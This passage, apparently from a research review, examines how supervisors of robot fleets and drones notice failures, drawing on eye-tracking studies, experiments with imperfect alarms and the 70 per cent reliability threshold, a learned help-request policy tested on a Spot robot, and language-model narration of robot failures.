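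The remedy also appeared at the start of the low-battery event, whether or not the person was tunnelling. A more selective system could withhold it until the person's gaze indicated tunnelling, as the drone system in the previous section did with its cues. Regis and colleagues looked for signs of tunnelling that would work on any screen, without a programmer having to mark out its parts. During the low-battery event, people with ordinary signals moved their eyes more slowly overall than people who had seen the explanation. But the people with ordinary signals were still steering, while the others had mostly stopped, so slow eye movement may indicate careful driving rather than tunnelling. A trigger based on slow eye movement would need testing on people who are concentrating for good reason.

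### What draws the eyes when nothing is marked

On an unflagged display, the robots' own behaviour has to attract the supervisor's attention. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, studied which behaviours do this. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of recorded video of two robots at work in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. The screen showed three camera views of each robot, with nothing highlighted.

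For each kind of behaviour, Zhou and colleagues calculated an attraction score:

attraction = share of gaze shifts to the other robot that arrived during the behaviour / share of time that the behaviour took up

If a robot spent 10 per cent of the time grasping things and drew 20 per cent of the gaze shifts during that time, grasping would score 2. A score of 1 means that a behaviour drew as many gaze shifts as its duration would predict. Fine movements of the arm and gripper and actions with a clear goal scored above 1, while driving around and standing idle scored below 1.

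This is a problem for unflagged displays because many failures look like idleness. A robot that has stopped, lost its connection or got stuck shows no movement for the supervisor to follow. One participant described getting bored when a robot became stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to find something new. If working supervisors behave in the same way, a robot that is moving normally will draw their gaze away from a stalled one, and an alert for stopped robots will help more than an alert for robots doing something visibly odd.

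These results are limited evidence about supervisors, though, because the participants were novices and nobody had asked them to find failures. A person whose job is to restart stuck robots has good reason to check the inactive ones. The participants also had to talk to the robots as they watched, which probably affected where they looked. Those who watched the same type of scene agreed fairly strongly on which actions were attractive, but agreement across the whole group was modest, so the ranking may not apply in a warehouse or a field.

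Eye tracking cannot show why someone looked, so Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to explain their gaze shifts using a replay. Half the participants ranked the robot's behaviour as the most important influence. But people can easily produce such explanations afterwards, and one participant could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or had created a false memory. The same doubt applies to what Bahodi and colleagues' students said about how they had watched the warnings.

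### How long things wait

*HRI-SA* (Senaratne, Attfield and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how long supervisors take to notice things in a longer, more realistic task. Thirty people explored a simulated tunnel with one robot and a cave with two, looking for signs of disaster victims. The robots sent back pictures of objects for the operator to check, and the pictures appeared in a list in a second window. The operator also had to steer the robots through narrow passages and correct them when they took a wrong turn.

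The dataset records two kinds of delay:

- *Perceptual delay* runs from the moment an object enters the list to the moment the operator starts checking it.
- *Comprehension delay* runs from the moment a robot starts to struggle or go the wrong way to the moment the operator stops it or takes over. If nobody steps in, it ends when the robot has moved on.

The second is closer to an unflagged failure, because the operator has to infer the problem from the map, the cameras and the robot's position.

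Senaratne and colleagues do not report an average for either delay. In 1,155 of 7,226 samples (16 per cent), taken every five seconds, at least one object had been waiting for 30 seconds or more, although they had asked people to check objects as soon as possible and within a minute at most. The share of objects that waited this long could be quite different, because one forgotten object adds to the count every five seconds until someone opens it.

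A long wait also doesn't prove that the operator failed to notice the object. Someone steering a robot under a low roof may know about the object and leave it until later. The measured wait ends only when the operator opens the object, so it includes both the time before the operator notices it and the time it then spends in a queue. Cummings and Mitchell tried to separate these two delays.

Gaze could help to separate them, and Senaratne and colleagues tested a first version of this idea. Flagging every moment when something was on the list caught all the long waits, but only 42 per cent of the flags were correct. A program that combined the state of the list with eye movements caught 92 per cent of the long waits, and 73 per cent of its flags were correct. Having fewer unnecessary flags would suit the participants who complained that robot interfaces often send alerts about things the operator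 is already dealing with.

The result for eye movements alone is less certain. The paper reports that a program using only eye movements detected 89 per cent of long waits and that 57 per cent of its flags were correct, but it lists the same figures, including the variation between groups, for a different program that used both kinds of data. One of the two entries is probably a copying error.

### What a fixation can and cannot prove

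Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, argue against using eye tracking as the only measure of what pilots know. Their main example is an experiment by Nadine Sarter and colleagues in a Boeing 747 simulator. The experimenters set the autopilot to a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure that the autopilot was in the right mode. Nine of the other 16 fixated on the label of the wrong mode and did nothing about it.

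Those nine pilots may not have taken in the label, or they may have read it correctly without knowing what the mode would do. The eye tracker gives the same record in both cases. A brighter label might help pilots who didn't take it in, but only training would help those who didn't know what the mode would do.

Mumaw and Billman describe several ways in which pilots can look at something without taking it in. Pilots can daydream while looking at their instruments, or listen to a complicated radio message while looking at an unrelated display. They can also look at a setting and see the value they expect instead of the one shown. In the best-known laboratory demonstration, about half the people who were following the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it.

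People can also notice an alert without looking directly at it, because they pick up movement and flashes from the corner of the eye. The students in Gartenberg and colleagues' study often looked at the threatened drone or its target without fixating on the flashing hazard. But people can hardly make out small text or a subtle change of colour without looking at it, so for those alerts a missing fixation is still better evidence that someone missed the alert than a fixation is that they noticed it. The nine French operators who never looked at the battery icon are a convincing case because they also said later that they had not noticed it.

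The studies also differ in the minimum duration they set for a fixation. Wu and Feit required 50 milliseconds, Senaratne and colleagues 60, and Regis and colleagues 100. A brief glance at an alert could therefore count as a fixation in one study but not in another.

Gaze data can support the claim that alerts attract the eyes, and they do so strongly in Wu and Feit's task. But alerts do not always have this effect, as the results for the air traffic students and especially the French operators show. The claim that alerts improve detection needs evidence of what people did. Wu and Feit also measured this, and found that detection rose from 75 to 96 per cent of situations. Their experiment therefore supports both claims for a correct highlight placed directly on the problem.

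Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right action may be the best single measure, since a person who takes it has usually looked, noticed and understood. This works better for a pilot who has to choose the correct autopilot mode than for someone who presses one key whenever a screen turns yellow. A stricter version of the drone task would have people select the faulty drone and the remedy, so that they had to read the display to respond correctly. Mumaw and Billman also recommend checking what people know about the system. Sarter's team did this by asking the pilots how each autopilot mode behaved, which can help distinguish a pilot who overlooked the label from one who never knew what it meant.

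## What happens when alerts miss failures or sound without cause

Bahodi and colleagues' orange icon was always right, and Wu and Feit's highlight never gave a false alarm. In real use, alerts miss failures and sound without cause. Dust on a sensor may hide a stalled robot, and a gust of wind may set off a warning about a drone that is flying normally. Experiments with perfect alerts show the most that alerts can help. They can't show how many alerts people still act on after a run of false ones, or how many failures people catch themselves when no alert appears. The break-even formula can't be calculated without both numbers.

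In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people watched three automated displays at once. The automation was right 70 per cent of the time on one display, 85 per cent on another and 95 per cent on the third. People overlooked its misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and overlooked more errors of both kinds when they had more work to do. The difference makes sense because people can notice and check a false alarm, but a miss produces no alert to prompt them.

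More surprisingly, eye tracking showed that people spread their gaze about equally over the three displays, although the worst one made six times as many errors as the best. SEEV would predict more looks at the display that made more errors. The share of errors that people caught also hardly varied with reliability, so given equal numbers of decisions, they must have missed about six times as many errors on the worst display as on the best. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default form one level of trust for the whole system. Participants may instead not have learned which displays were less reliable, in which case looking at all three equally was reasonable. Either way, designers cannot assume that supervisors will keep a closer watch on the robots whose alerts are the least dependable.

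Researchers are still studying how well people judge the quality of an alert system. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (2026) examines how users' estimates vary with their experience of the system and with how obvious its errors are. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* studies automation that gets worse without warning, using data from people who inspected phone screens for scratches. It measures how much reliability has to drop before people have an even chance of reporting a failure within a given time. The same measure would suit robot alerts, since sensors often deteriorate slowly.

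### Drone pilots with reliable alerts

Most of what is known about faulty alerts for drone operators comes from one series of experiments at the University of Illinois. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) reported the first of these, which used alerts that worked. Eighteen student pilots each flew a simulated drone on three long missions. They navigated, searched the camera picture for camouflaged bunkers and watched four gauges in which a white bar moved up and down. When a system failed, its bar drifted into a red zone and stayed there for about 30 seconds. On one of the missions, a sound announced each failure.

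Pilots detected more failures with the sound (p < .01) and dealt with them faster. Both improvements occurred while they were setting a course or flying straight. When a pilot had zoomed in to inspect a target, the sound made no reliable difference to detection or speed. Wickens and Dixon suggest that these pilots either did not notice the sound or chose to deal with the failure later. Detection also had little room to improve, since pilots detected more than 86 per cent of failures in every phase of flight.

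The experiment does not isolate the alarm's effect, because the pilots on that mission also heard their instructions instead of reading them. On another mission, no alarm sounded, but having an autopilot steer the drone also raised the detection rate. Relieving a supervisor of another task can therefore provide some of the benefit of an alert.

In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) repeated the comparison with 24 pilots who flew either one drone or two. A second drone made every task harder, and both the sounds and the autopilot reduced this effect. Speech and other sounds helped most with system failures, which pilots could handle largely in parallel with their other work.

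### The same task with faulty alerts

Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) next tested unreliable alarms in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. They divided 39 student pilots into four groups. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that missed one of the ten failures and gave three false alarms, and one had an alarm that missed three failures and gave one false alarm. They told the pilots which kind of mistake to expect but not how often it would happen. In the table, "busy" means that the pilot was inspecting a target when the failure occurred.

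| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, busy | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| Response time, not busy | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Camouflaged targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Looking time spent on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Delay before first look at the gauges, busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

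Pilots who were not busy detected every failure in all four groups, and even a faulty alarm cut their response time by more than half. But busy pilots with a faulty alarm detected far fewer failures than those with no alarm, which is the clearest evidence in the drone experiments that a faulty alert can be worse than an unflagged display.

The pilots who had frequent false alarms must have ignored many true ones. If the alarm flagged nine in ten of the failures that occurred while they were busy, their detection rate of 42 per cent means they acted on fewer than half of the true alarms. Yet by the experimenters' count, nine of the twelve alarms they heard in the whole experiment were true. This was a strong reaction to three false alarms, and the task they were doing probably explains much of it. To inspect a target, they had to steer a zoomed-in camera around a moving picture, which is hard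 to interrupt for an alarm that might be false.

The statistical tests imply usable data from only about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group. If half of each pilot's failures came during busy periods, each percentage in the top row is based on fewer than 40 failures. The gap between 92 and 42 per cent is probably real, but the exact figures are uncertain. The results for camouflaged targets are weaker, because the overall difference was only marginal (p = .10) and pilots with a perfect alarm found fewer targets than pilots with none.

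Wickens and colleagues also estimate that pilots with frequent false alarms spent about 7.5 seconds checking the gauges before they responded. They get this figure by comparing the extra response time with the extra delay before the first look. The two averages may not cover the same failures, though, because the unaided pilots' average first look came later than their average response. In the 2002 experiment, the laboratory counted each undetected failure as a 30-second response. If it did so again, pilots took about 14 seconds to respond to the failures they reported when false alarms were frequent, and under 4 seconds when misses were frequent. Much of the apparent checking time would then come from the 30-second values given to unreported failures.

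### Does each kind of error do its own damage?

False alarms would make a perfectly sensible operator less likely to act on an alarm (compliance) but no less likely to trust its silence (reliance), and misses would do the reverse. If real operators behave this way too, a designer who sets an alarm's threshold to accept more false alarms and avoid misses can expect only compliance to fall.

Part of the 2005 data fits this well. Pilots whose alarm often missed failures spent more time looking at the gauges than pilots with no alarm, and when it sounded, they looked as quickly as pilots with a perfect alarm. The results for pilots whose alarm often sounded falsely fit less well. That alarm flagged nearly every failure, so they could have ignored the gauges while it was silent, but they looked at them about as much as pilots with no alarm.

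Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a more sensitive test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched one gauge. The gauge was deliberately awkward to read. To tell whether a reading was out of range, students had to add up two scales and compare the result with a limit that changed every 30 seconds. The 80 trials that counted included 40 failures. One faulty aid announced all 40 but also gave 32 false alarms, while the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. Participants again knew which sort of mistake to expect.

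| | No aid | Perfect aid | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) of the person with the aid | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, failures that the aid flagged | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms made people slower and less accurate than having no aid. Misses did not make people slower or less accurate to a statistically reliable degree. They also did not reduce compliance, since people with the miss-prone aid responded to its rare alerts as fast as people with a perfect aid.

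False alarms reduced reliance. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick error in the seconds before any failure or alarm, when people with the false-alarm-prone aid had no reason to look at the gauge. Their average error was 243, compared with 182 for people with the miss-prone aid. The report's text gives 98 without an aid and 131 with a perfect one, but it also describes performance as better with the perfect aid, so these two numbers are probably swapped. Either way, people with frequent false alarms tracked much worse than people with a perfect aid, even on trials where the aid stayed silent (p < .01).

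Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons. False alarms are so noticeable and annoying that they may damage trust in the whole device. People may look at the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alarm. Or the number of interruptions may be disruptive, since the false-alarm-prone aid gave an alert on 72 of the 80 trials and the miss-prone aid on only eight. The two aids made the same number of mistakes, but this difference in interruptions makes the comparison less even than it looks.

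The experiment also measured how often people working with alerts catch unflagged failures, a figure that theory could not supply. When the miss-prone aid stayed silent during a failure, people still reported it 95 per cent of the time. The unaided group's sensitivity corresponds to catching roughly 94 per cent, assuming no bias towards or against reporting. There was thus no sign of lost vigilance, although the watchfulness of people with the miss-prone aid also led them to report failures on 18 per cent of the normal trials.

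This is only slightly reassuring, because the aid missed four failures in five. Its users knew that it missed failures, so they had little reason to rely on it. An alert that misses one failure in fifty and has worked well for months is more dangerous, and no experiment in this series tested anything close to that. Foroughi and colleagues found that people caught about the same share of errors at 95 per cent reliability as at 70, which is somewhat encouraging. But those people watched all three displays in the same session, and the less reliable displays may have kept them alert when watching the most reliable one.

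### When more false alarms helped

Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* seems to contradict these findings. Their student pilots also worked a joystick while watching a display, in this case for aircraft on course to pass within three miles. In the first experiment, the alert missed ten conflicts and gave ten false alarms in 80 encounters. In the second, with a lower threshold, it missed four and gave 16 false alarms. The pilots did better with the second alert. Their sensitivity to conflicts rose from 1.89 to 3.38, and their tracking error fell from about 274 to 245 (p = .05).

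The comparison is between two groups of twelve pilots in separate experiments, so differences between the pilots could have contributed. Wickens and Colcombe also say they can't fully explain the jump in sensitivity, since the two alerts were almost equally good at telling conflicts from safe passes. Still, the results differ less from the others than they seem to. Lowering the threshold added six false alarms but also removed six misses, so the pilots had less reason to watch the traffic while the alert was silent. About 70 per cent of the alerts in the second experiment were true, compared with 56 per cent for Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm-prone aid. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their advice to systems where most alerts are false, as can happen in air traffic control.

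The evidence is mixed even within this work. Colcombe's doctoral dissertation reports that aids with higher false-alarm rates made people worse at the other task, with more tracking error and poorer working memory.

Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled results from many experiments and separated three responses: following the aid without checking, going against it, and checking first. People followed alarms blindly more often when more of the alarms were true, and relied blindly on silence more often when silence was more trustworthy. They checked less as alarms and silence became more trustworthy. Misses seemed to affect checking more than false alarms did, though the difference was not quite significant (p = .08). In Schuler's own experiment, 125 people in five groups adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, which supports the idea that the two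 reactions are independent.

Whether operators can check an alarm may explain much of the disagreement. Schuler describes four experiments by Manzey and colleagues in a simulated chemical plant, where the share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When most alarms were false, people who could not check them ignored many, while those who could check ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort. But when their other work became heavier, the people who could check began to ignore alarms again. The busy drone pilots were in a similar position, since they could check the gauges only by abandoning a target.

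The simple version of the theory, in which each kind of error has its own separate effect, is probably wrong for false alarms but holds up better for misses. It is harder to say whether people have one kind of trust or two, and Dixon and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out a single process. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines the question with drones again, using a collision-avoidance aid biased towards either misses or false alarms.

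For a robot fleet, this suggests judging a false alarm by what the supervisor must do to dismiss it. A low alert threshold is sensible if a glance at the map is enough, but it may not be if the supervisor has to stop manually driving another robot.

### The 70 per cent threshold

Designers want to know how reliable an alert must be to be worth having. The usual answer is about 70 per cent, from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how Wickens and Dixon arrived at that figure and repeats their synthesis with a better method.

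The synthesis compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid in 35 cases. A case scored 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, −1 if it significantly worsened it and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few extreme cases scored 2 or −2. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line to the scores against reliability, the share of all the aid's decisions that were correct. The line crossed zero at 70 per cent reliability, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 63 to 77.

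Scoring by statistical significance loses information. A trivial benefit scores 1 if the experiment is large enough, and a big one scores 0 if the experiment is small. Rein and colleagues instead used the size of each effect in standard deviations, d, and dropped studies that did not properly compare an aid with no aid. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they got

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

which is zero at a reliability of 0.65. That is close to the old figure, but the confidence interval now ran from 39 to 72 per cent. Reliability accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in d.

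The evidence of harm behind the threshold is also narrow. Only two of the 12 studies had any results in which people did worse with the aid, and both came from the Illinois group: an earlier drone experiment and Dixon and colleagues' gauge task. Without those two studies, the line would not cross from benefit into harm. At reliabilities between 60 and 67 per cent, the effects ranged from 2.4 standard deviations worse with the aid to 3.2 better, so knowing that an alert is 65 per cent reliable is a poor guide to whether it will help.

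The operator's workload may matter more. All 19 single-task comparisons favoured the aid, while nine of the 15 comparisons with several tasks went against it. The single-task studies generally used more reliable aids, so the effects of workload and reliability are hard to separate. But in at least three of those studies, people did better with an aid than without one even though it was right only 67 to 75 per cent of the time. The drone pilots showed the same contrast within one experiment, where the faulty alarms helped pilots who were free to respond and hurt those who were busy.

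An alert's measured reliability depends on how many correct silences one counts. If one check in a hundred involves a failure, an alert that never sounds is 99 per cent reliable when every correct silence is counted. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with a tool that predicts when aircraft will come too close together. The tool scored above the whole confidence interval when they counted every safe pair of aircraft it had rightly left alone, and below the interval when they counted none. The Illinois experiments are inconsistent in the same way. The drone alarm and the gauge aid are both "60 per cent reliable", but the drone alarm's figure sets four errors against ten failures and ignores correct silences, while the gauge aid's figure includes them.

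Rein and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between an aid's benefit and either its hit rate or the share of its alerts that were true. A higher false-alarm rate seemed to go with a smaller benefit, but the trend reversed when they removed four extreme results.

The 70 per cent figure is therefore best treated as a warning that a poor alert can do harm, particularly when the operator is busy, rather than as a minimum standard. A designer has to compare the display with and without the alert while the supervisor is also doing their other work.

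### Robot teams with half their alarms missing

In the search-and-rescue experiment with 48 students, people repaired fewer robots when alarms reported only half of all failures than when they reported 90 per cent. *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2012), apparently the first report of that experiment, also found that operators with the better alarms got to new problems sooner. Overall performance was about the same whether the screen showed all the alarms or one at a time.

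Workload was higher with the better alarms, probably because each extra alarm meant another robot to drive by hand. The poor alarms left more failures for people to find unaided, but the failures they didn't notice added nothing to their workload. A low workload rating may therefore only mean that the operator does not know how much is going wrong.

Every group in the experiment had alarms, so the results can't show whether alarms that miss half of all failures are worse than no alarms. The experiment also tested only missing alarms, not false ones. Gartenberg and colleagues' test of misplaced cues likewise had no group without cues.

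### Alerts that admit doubt

If false alarms do harm because people can't tell them from true ones, an alert could show how likely a failure is. Researchers call this a likelihood alert. For example, a robot that has certainly stopped might get a red icon, and one that may be slipping in mud might get an amber one. The supervisor could respond to red immediately and leave amber until there was a free moment.

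Wickens and Colcombe cite two early experiments with encouraging results for likelihood alerts. In a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues, a likelihood alert improved performance on the alerted task when people's other task was difficult. In a 2002 experiment by St. John and Manes, a likelihood alert made people more accurate at a visual search. But the benefit of postponing doubtful alerts should appear in the other task, which did not improve in the 1988 experiment, and the 2002 experiment had no second task.

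Wickens and Colcombe compared an ordinary on-off alert with a likelihood alert, which added a middle level: an amber border around the traffic display, or a voice saying "traffic traffic" instead of "conflict conflict". Pilots used each type in half of their sessions. Wickens and Colcombe expected the likelihood alert to improve tracking because pilots would no longer rush to look at every alert. In the first experiment, pilots tracked slightly worse with the likelihood alert, with an average error of 282 against 265 with the on-off alert (p < .05), mainly because of the amber border. With the likelihood alert, they responded to conflicts faster when tracking was easy but slower when it was hard. In the second experiment, when tracking was hard, the amber border again slowed pilots and the likelihood alert made them less accurate. Colcombe's dissertation similarly reports that likelihood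 alerts did not make up for the harm done by extra false alarms.

So the extra level failed when people were busiest, which is when it should be most useful. Sorkin and colleagues found the opposite. One reason for the failure may be that deciding what to do about "maybe" takes some thought. With an on-off alert, the pilot doesn't have to make that decision.

The experimenters' choice of when to show the middle level probably made things worse. It appeared only when another aircraft would pass three miles away, which counted as a conflict, or four miles away, which did not. About half of these alerts were true, so pilots had to decide for themselves in the cases that are hardest to judge by eye. A middle level would make more sense for events that software can't reliably classify but a person can judge at a glance. For example, software may be unable to distinguish a stuck robot from one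 waiting at a gate, while a supervisor can see the difference on camera. These experiments didn't test likelihood alerts for such events.

People may also use good information poorly. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a fairly sensitive aid (d′ = 3) gave both a yes-or-no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The people who used it performed close to the least efficient strategy the researchers modelled, and they combined the aid's judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combine theirs. The main problem was that they used the aid too little.

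A more modest option is to tell supervisors in advance how often the alerts are right, instead of grading each alert. Schuler found that people given this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn from experience. This approach takes almost no effort and adds no new kind of alert to interpret, but the fleet operator has to measure how often the alerts are right under working conditions rather than in the laboratory.

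## Tests with a real robot and with video of driverless vehicles

In most of the experiments so far, the experimenter decided when something would go wrong and therefore knew which alerts were true. Outdoors, a robot can get stuck on difficult ground without anyone planning it, and for a while nobody may be able to tell whether it needs help or is about to free itself. Jiang and colleagues tested alerts under these conditions with Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, as it explored and mapped an outdoor site.

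Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised the robot for three ten-minute sessions in random order. One session had no alerts, one had alerts from a fixed rule and one had alerts from a learned policy. Supervisors who thought the robot was in difficulty could mark a point on the map for it to walk to, and it then resumed exploring by itself. Throughout each session, the robot also sent pictures of objects it had detected, and supervisors had to accept or reject the label on each one. This second task drew their attention away from the map, which is when an alert should be most useful.

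### Two rules for asking for help

The fixed rule produced an alert in either of two cases:

- The robot had moved less than four centimetres for more than 12 seconds.
- The explored area had not grown for ten seconds, even if the robot was moving.

The second test flags a robot going in circles, but also one crossing mapped ground to reach somewhere new. Jiang and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many combinations in simulation, so they were comparing the learned policy with a properly tuned alternative.

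The learned policy came from reinforcement learning on 134 recorded runs in simulated tunnels. It works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in the last 100 time steps of data, including the robot's speed, the growth of the explored area, the time since the last alert and a map of nearby obstacles.
2. It estimates the total future score if the robot asks for help now, and the total if the robot carries on alone.
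3. The robot asks if the first estimate is higher.

During training, the network also had to predict how much progress the robot would make by itself and how much a person's help would achieve.

The robot earns one point for each step in which the explored area grows and loses one for each step in which it does not. If an alert brings help and the explored area then grows, the reward is

reward = 1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−growth in area))

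which lies between 6 and 11. An alert costs one point if the help leads nowhere, or if nobody helps and the robot gets going anyway. If nobody helps and the robot stays stuck, the alert earns a point, because it was justified.

This formula scores very useful help barely higher than useful help. If area is measured in square metres, 3 square metres of new ground earn 10.5 points and 30 earn 11. The formula also subtracts nothing for the interruption, whereas Klößner and colleagues' highlighting program includes such a penalty. The policy still asked for help less often than the fixed rule, even though a successful alert adds far more points than a wasted one subtracts. The policy also takes no account of where the supervisor is looking, so it cannot hold back an alert about a problem the person has already seen.

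### More ground from fewer alerts

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Number of alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

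The robot explored significantly more ground with the learned policy than in either other condition (p < .001 for both), and supervisors reported less workload. The difference in recovery time was not quite significant (p = .056), and trust did not differ reliably.

The comparison between the first two columns matters more for the choice between an alert and an unflagged display. Fixed-rule alerts added only 27 square metres, or about 5 per cent, while individual totals in each condition had a standard deviation of more than 100. Jiang and colleagues report no separate test of this difference, so it could be due to chance. The fixed-rule alert, an ordinary threshold alarm like those in many working systems, may therefore have done little for the mission.

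The fixed rule seems to have done more for the supervisors' comfort than for their performance, since it produced about a quarter of the learned policy's gain in area but almost two thirds of its reduction in workload. Several participants found it hard to divide their attention between the robot and the pictures, and one wrote that it was "great to have assistance while I was verifying objects". The students in Bahodi and colleagues' study reported a similar feeling of ease with three robots.

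The learned policy probably did so much better partly because it sent fewer alerts that led to nothing. Multiplying the averages gives about nine such alerts per session under the fixed rule and about four under the learned policy, while successful alerts fell only from about eight to about seven. Some of the unsuccessful alerts probably distracted people from the pictures. Others may have led them to send the robot somewhere useless, wasting exploring time and cancelling part of the benefit of the good alerts. The learned policy may also have sent alerts at moments when help achieved more.

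The study's results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it measured neither gaze nor detection. It does not report how often the robot got into trouble, or how often and how soon the supervisor noticed. Recovery time was measured from the alert, so there is no equivalent measure for the session without alerts. The published measures also omit how accurately people checked the pictures, so the robot may have covered more ground at the expense of that task. Well-chosen alerts improved the result of a real mission, but the experiment does not show that they improved monitoring.

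It is also unclear how much of the gain required reinforcement learning. In simulation, Jiang and colleagues tried a simpler rule that asked for help whenever the network predicted that the robot would make little progress alone and that a person would help at least somewhat. With simulated users modelled on experts, the robot covered 199 square metres under the fixed rule, 219 under the simpler rule and 232 under the full policy. With simulated novices, the figures were 190, 205 and 217. The simpler rule achieved more than half of the improvement, and the reasons for its alerts are easier to explain to a supervisor. Nobody has compared the simpler rule and the full policy with real people. The simulated users also answered every alert immediately, unlike people busy with pictures.

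### When help does not help

The data for the policy came from an earlier experiment by the same group, which explains why asking for help less often can be better. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. The robot never asked for help, but each person could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to measure how much ground the robot covered as a result.

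The 11 novices intervened earlier than more experienced users, giving the robot less time to recover on its own. The robot covered significantly more ground than it would have alone after interventions by the 11 intermediate and five experienced users, but not after interventions by novices (p = .13). In one tunnel, the robot did better without anyone's help. Yet novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, about the same as experienced users and well above the intermediates' 4.2.

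These group differences are less certain than the published statistical tests suggest, because the tests treat each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people, and only five users were experienced. The limit of one intervention per tunnel was also artificial, since a real supervisor can correct a bad waypoint by setting another. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a robot pausing at a junction looks stuck to someone who has never seen it work out a route.

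Most participants, especially novices, said they would rather have the robot ask for help than decide for themselves when to step in. But each alert can also prompt an intervention that may not help. If half of the alerts concern a robot that would have recovered on its own, novices will often intervene anyway. A policy that uses past results can withhold alerts in those cases.

The absence of an alert is harder to interpret under this policy, because alerts were most common when the network predicted both that the robot would make little progress alone and that a person could help. A robot stuck where people had rarely helped would be less likely to request help. An operator therefore could not safely assume that a robot without an alert was making progress, even when the policy worked as designed. This matters little for a robot exploring a field, but someone needs to know about a delivery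 robot blocking a pavement, even if no waypoint can free it. An unobtrusive status mark for "stuck, no help requested" would distinguish such a robot from one that is making progress.

### Written accounts of what went wrong

The alerts in the outdoor experiment carried a generic message, so the supervisor still had to work out what had happened. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, tested whether a written account makes that easier. Their system, RONAR, picks out key moments from a robot's recordings and uses a large language model to summarise what the camera showed, what the robot's parts were doing and how far it had got with its plan. It then turns the summaries into a short narration, which in "alert mode" covers only what needs the user's attention.

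Twenty-four people reviewed four recordings of a household robot failing to put a cup in a sink. Each person saw each failure once, with a different display each time: the raw video, the video with plots of the sensor readings, selected key frames without narration, or the key frames with narration. The researchers used every possible pairing of failures with displays across the group, so that no display would benefit from being shown with easier failures. Participants typed when the failure happened, then saw the correct time and explained the failure. Three robot experts judged the explanations.

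People with the written account, a short interpretation of the same data, were at least as accurate as people with the raw video and took much less time. Adding the sensor plots to the video did not make people more accurate.

This test measured diagnosis after the event, not monitoring, because each recording contained exactly one failure and the questions told people to look for it. Wang and colleagues also say their two-step method is slow enough to affect its use on a live robot.

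A written account can also leave out the failure. At the setting used, RONAR kept about 30 frames from an average recording of about 1,000. In 62 per cent of cases, one of those frames fell within a second and a half of the failure. In the rest, the system had to infer what happened from earlier or later moments. Participants could still check the video. A fluent account with a gap in it may be harder to doubt than an alarm that fails to sound, so a live display would also need to let operators check the video.

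The results date from 2024 and relied on GPT-4o, a much weaker model than those available now, so current systems may write better and faster accounts. A later paper on the same idea, *From Robot Execution Traces to Monitoring Graphs* (2026), uses newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 to summarise a robot's actions and scores the summaries by how close they are in meaning to reference texts. That is a reasonable check on the writing, but a summary could score well without helping a supervisor find a failure faster.

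### Boxes around hazards

A mark on a video is simpler than a written account, but people have to work out why it is there. In *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*, Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024) put 37 people in the role of remote operator of a driverless shuttle. Participants sat at three large monitors with a steering wheel and pedals and watched 15 half-minute videos of real streets, nine of which contained a hazard. The hazard had no marking, a box around it, or a box and a warning sign.

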